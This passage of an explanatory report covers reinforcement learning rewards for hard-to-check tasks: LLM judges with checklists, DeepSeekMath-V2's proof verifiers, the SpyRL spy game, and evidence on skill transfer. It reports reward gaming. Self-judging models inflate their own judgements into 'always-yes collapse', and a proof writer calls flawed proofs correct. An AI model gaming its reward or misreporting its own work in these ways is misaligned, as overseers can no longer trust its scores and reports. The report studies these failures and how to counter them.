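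Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use feedback from subject specialists in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used rubrics for open-ended questions and verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers. This combination worked better than either reward alone.

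### What a judge's mistakes cost

Researchers can measure how much a judge's mistakes harm training only on tasks that a program can also check. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used instructions with precise requirements, such as a word limit or a word to avoid. A program could check all of these requirements, but in the main training runs one language model turned each instruction into a checklist and another judged the response item by item. The reward was the share of items that the judge accepted.

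| Reward | Score on IFEval, a test of following instructions |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.9% |
| Checklist, judge with 20 billion parameters | 84.2% |
| Checklist, judge with 120 billion parameters | 85.0% |
| Program that checks the actual requirements | 88.9% |

The larger judge therefore provided about three-quarters of the improvement that a nearly perfect verifier did.

The marker would probably have done much worse without the checklist. When it judged whole responses at once, it accepted only 55 per cent of those that met every requirement. When it judged requirements one at a time, it accepted 86 per cent of those that were met, but it was still lenient, because it also accepted about 29 per cent of those that were not.

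Averaging over a checklist cancels some of a judge's errors. If the errors on K items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), so for ten items the standard deviation is at most 0.16. But averaging doesn't correct a judge that is too lenient on every item.

In shorter training runs, Dash and colleagues separated errors in the checklists from errors by the judge. With the larger judge, the model reached 84.0 per cent using the generated checklists and 86.6 per cent using lists of the true requirements. It reached 87.2 per cent with the checking program. Faulty checklists therefore lowered the score by 2.6 points, and the judge's mistakes lowered it by only 0.6. This is a problem for essays, which have no true list of requirements to use instead.

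Having the model judge its own responses could save computing power, but after 400 steps of training this way, its IFEval score had fallen from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent. The same parameters produced both the responses and the judgements, so training could raise the reward by making the judgements more lenient. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", because the judge ends up accepting nearly everything.

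To counter this, they trained the model on judgements with known answers and on its own recent responses, had it vote several times on each item, and penalised it for accepting items in responses that had failed overall. With these measures the score rose to 77.0 per cent. That run lasted only 100 steps, though, so it doesn't show that the measures would still work over 400.

### Teaching a model to find faults in proofs

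Mathematicians mostly agree on whether a proof is valid, but checking one written in ordinary prose takes an expert's time. Models that had learned from final answers were poor at it and often accepted proofs with obvious mistakes. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek trained a model to do this work:

1. Examples: the team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs, with 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw.
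2. Verifier: a model learned to list a proof's faults and predict its mark. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's.
3. Check on the verifier: the verifier could earn full reward for the right mark even if it had invented the faults. The team therefore trained another model to judge whether the reported faults were real, and included its judgement in the verifier's reward.
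4. Writer: another model learned to write proofs, using the verifier's mark as part of its reward.

The writer also had to assess its own proof. At first it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. The team corrected this with the reward

0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (mark for the self-assessment)

A writer that produces a worthless proof earns 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it accurately describes what is wrong. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the writer does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it submits the proof.

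As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and its proofs harder for people to mark. Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the team ran the verifier on each proof many times and used a vote among further checks to decide whether the faults it reported were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark held up, the proof received that mark. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof received a mark of 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. This procedure completely replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that its marks agreed well with experts' judgements.

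For the hardest problems, the finished model kept 64 candidate proofs, analysed each one 64 times and rewrote the best. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Human experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results show that the verifier's judgements were good enough to train on, though the comparison with contestants is unequal because the model could do far more work than a contestant has time for.

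The method suits tasks where experts are expensive but agree. It would be harder to use for essays, because the experts' marks in the first step would often conflict. If the developers averaged the marks, the verifier would learn to reward writing that no expert objects to.

### A game in place of a judge

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes a way to train on open-ended tasks without a judge's mark or a rubric. It turns the task into a game with a hidden fact that the computer already knows. 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, in *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026), explains how the game, called SpyRL, works:

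1. The computer picks a text, such as a government report, and secretly makes one player the spy.
2. The other players receive the whole text. The spy receives a copy with important parts masked.
3. Every player writes a summary.
4. The players read all the summaries and vote on who the spy is.
5. Players earn a reward for identifying the spy, and their summaries earn less the more suspicion they attract.

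The computer chose the spy, so it can score the votes exactly. A weak summary looks like it was written by someone who missed part of the text, so players learn to write complete and coherent summaries. For creative writing, the spy receives an incomplete prompt instead of an incomplete report.

The training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for overlap with reference summaries from 30.2 to 36.7. Ten doctoral students compared 400 samples of creative writing without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's in 80 per cent of comparisons on one benchmark and 85 per cent on another.

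These are strong results for a reward that never directly measures whether a story is good. But the game rewards writing that doesn't seem to be missing anything, and a complete story can still be dull. The students compared the trained model with other small models, so their votes don't show how far the method could go. If training continued long enough, players might also learn to avoid suspicion in ways readers wouldn't enjoy, as happens with other imperfect verifiers.

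### The laboratories' bet on transfer

Developers could also leave hard-to-check tasks out of training and rely on transfer from verifiable ones. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes this as the AI labs' current bet. The labs expect a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments to learn general skills, such as making progress on a vague project for weeks despite mistakes and setbacks.

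Patel gives the optimists' case as well as his own doubts. By his figure, training a model takes about a million times as many examples as a person needs. But a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, so how fast a model learns within a single conversation matters more. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, it might learn the job without any change to its parameters. Optimists also point out that many problems in language processing once seemed fundamental but were solved as models grew.

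#### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a small version of this bet. It first compared more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics. Those trained with RL usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some.

The existing models also differed in size and training data, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's solutions and another using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table gives the average score across four benchmarks in each group.

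| Benchmarks | Base model | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and false statements | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

RL on mathematics alone therefore improved the average score in every group. This is evidence for transfer, but the averages make it look broader than it was. In the second group, other reasoning, the score on a planning test rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent, while scores on the other three tests rose much less. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer as the average relative gain on other tests, expressed as a percentage of the gain on mathematics. For other reasoning this was about 80 per cent, but without the planning test it would be about 15 per cent.

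Base models often do badly on tests because they don't answer in the expected form. This may explain part of the jump in the planning score, since imitation raised it just as much. In the third group, the score for answering questions about a conversation rose from 10.0 to 28.2 per cent, while the score for instruction-following hardly changed, from 69.2 to 70.0.

A program could also check the answers on all these tests, so better scores are weak evidence that mathematics practice would help a model write a persuasive essay or advise a client.

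Dash and colleagues found some transfer in the opposite direction. They trained a model only on following instructions, and with the larger judge providing the reward, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 35.7 to 40.0 per cent. With the checking program providing the reward, the score rose only to 36.8 per cent, although that model followed instructions better. So it is not clear that better instruction-following caused the gain in mathematics.

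#### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional video games from the picture on the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025, *SIMA 2*) trained it in ten virtual worlds. They started with a small version of Google's Gemini model, trained it to imitate recordings of people playing, and then trained it with RL on tasks whose results a program could check.

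The team then tested SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on, including ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 kinds of task, such as mining coal or fighting zombies. In each game it did more than ten percentage points better than the first SIMA, which was not built on a general language model.

These tasks are hard for human beginners too. SIMA Team recruited people who had played other video games but never these. On their first attempts at a sample of the tasks, they succeeded 19 per cent of the time in Minecraft and 32 per cent in ASKA. The team says SIMA 2's initial performance was approaching this level, but warns against a direct comparison because people often failed by running out of time, whereas agents failed by exploring badly. People also improved so quickly that they were no longer beginners after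 two or three tasks.

SIMA 2 supports the bet, because practice in some worlds gave it skills that worked in others. Those skills did not come from Gemini's general training alone. Without the added training, the small Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2 per cent of tasks in the ten training worlds, and a larger one on 7.0 per cent. The added training also lowered the model's scores, in relative terms, by 15 per cent on competition mathematics and 20 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

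SIMA 2 could also keep learning in ASKA without human examples. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another used a rubric to score recordings of SIMA 2's attempts out of 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. At first, SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it succeeded on all of them and scored higher on average than experienced players.

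The same Gemini model scored SIMA 2 during and after training, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly. A separate test is more convincing. In an hour of play under human instruction, an agent that had trained on its own tasks in ASKA got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter.

ASKA and Minecraft still have a lot in common with the training games, several of which involve gathering materials and building things. The team also tried a story-driven game called The Gunk, which has an unfamiliar suction tool. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions throughout. This suggests that its skills transfer to a rather different game, but not that it can decide what to do there.

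#### Professional and open-ended work

Professional work provides a more direct test, but the results are hard to interpret. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, has tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, drawn from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the person's 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 that December.

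This shows that models were improving quickly at work that only experts could mark, but not that the improvement came from transfer. AI labs also pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write practice tasks in their own fields, so a model may have trained on very similar work.

The laboratories' bet depends on transfer from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, and the 2026 evidence for this also has gaps. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence of transfer, but a program scores the games, so they are checkable too. The SpyRL experiment, which used human readers, found that practice at summarising improved creative writing and vice versa, but both of those tasks are open-ended.

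### Four expectations about transfer

Karpathy expects AI to advance unevenly across tasks. If he is right, models should soon get much better at a task once somebody invents an easy way to score it, while similar tasks without a score should keep lagging.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more pessimistic about transfer. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. Sutskever also suspected that companies choose their RL tasks with benchmarks in mind. That would help explain why a model with excellent scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first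 when asked to fix the second. His view implies that adding environments will keep raising scores on similar tasks without giving models a person's ability to learn new ones, which he thinks requires a better way of learning.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws a similar conclusion from the fact that the laboratories buy environments that teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argues that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they are not, AI that can do everything people can is not close.

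Teaching a common tool once during training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately, even if each copy could. Patel accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or even one day. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks the reply missed the point, because a human assistant can learn how one laboratory prepares its slides without anyone building a training programme for it.

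By June 2026 Patel was more positive about training on verifiable tasks, although he still called how well it generalises an open question. He now thinks it makes an agent competent enough to start real work, and that the agent can then improve through experience on the job. He imagines an AI system at the end of 2027 that works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down. The lessons of a good week would go back into the shared model. He predicts that most improvement will eventually come after a model's release, though in December 2025 he wrote that learning on the job at a human level might need another five to ten years.

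One of Patel's arguments against strong transfer is rather weak. Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when users give it long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks won't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model can handle, which is only part of what makes a long project difficult.

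Those who expect broad training to be enough make the boldest prediction, that a model trained only on repeatable tasks should do well at work unlike any of them by learning what it needs as it goes. In Patel's extreme test cases, such a model should have been able to give Lyndon Johnson advice that improved on his own judgement about how to win his 1948 Senate race, or to build SpaceX from 100 million dollars in 2002.

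A laboratory could run a more practical test by leaving all legal tasks out of a model's RL training and then having lawyers mark its legal work blind. If broad training is enough, this model should do about as well as one whose RL training included legal tasks. If Karpathy is right, it should do worse until someone finds a way to score legal work automatically. If Sutskever is right, it should still do worse after ten times as much RL training in other fields. Patel would expect it to catch up through experience in a law firm, if it could retain what it learned there. Both models would have been trained on a lot of legal text before RL began, so the test would measure only how well the skills learned through RL transfer.
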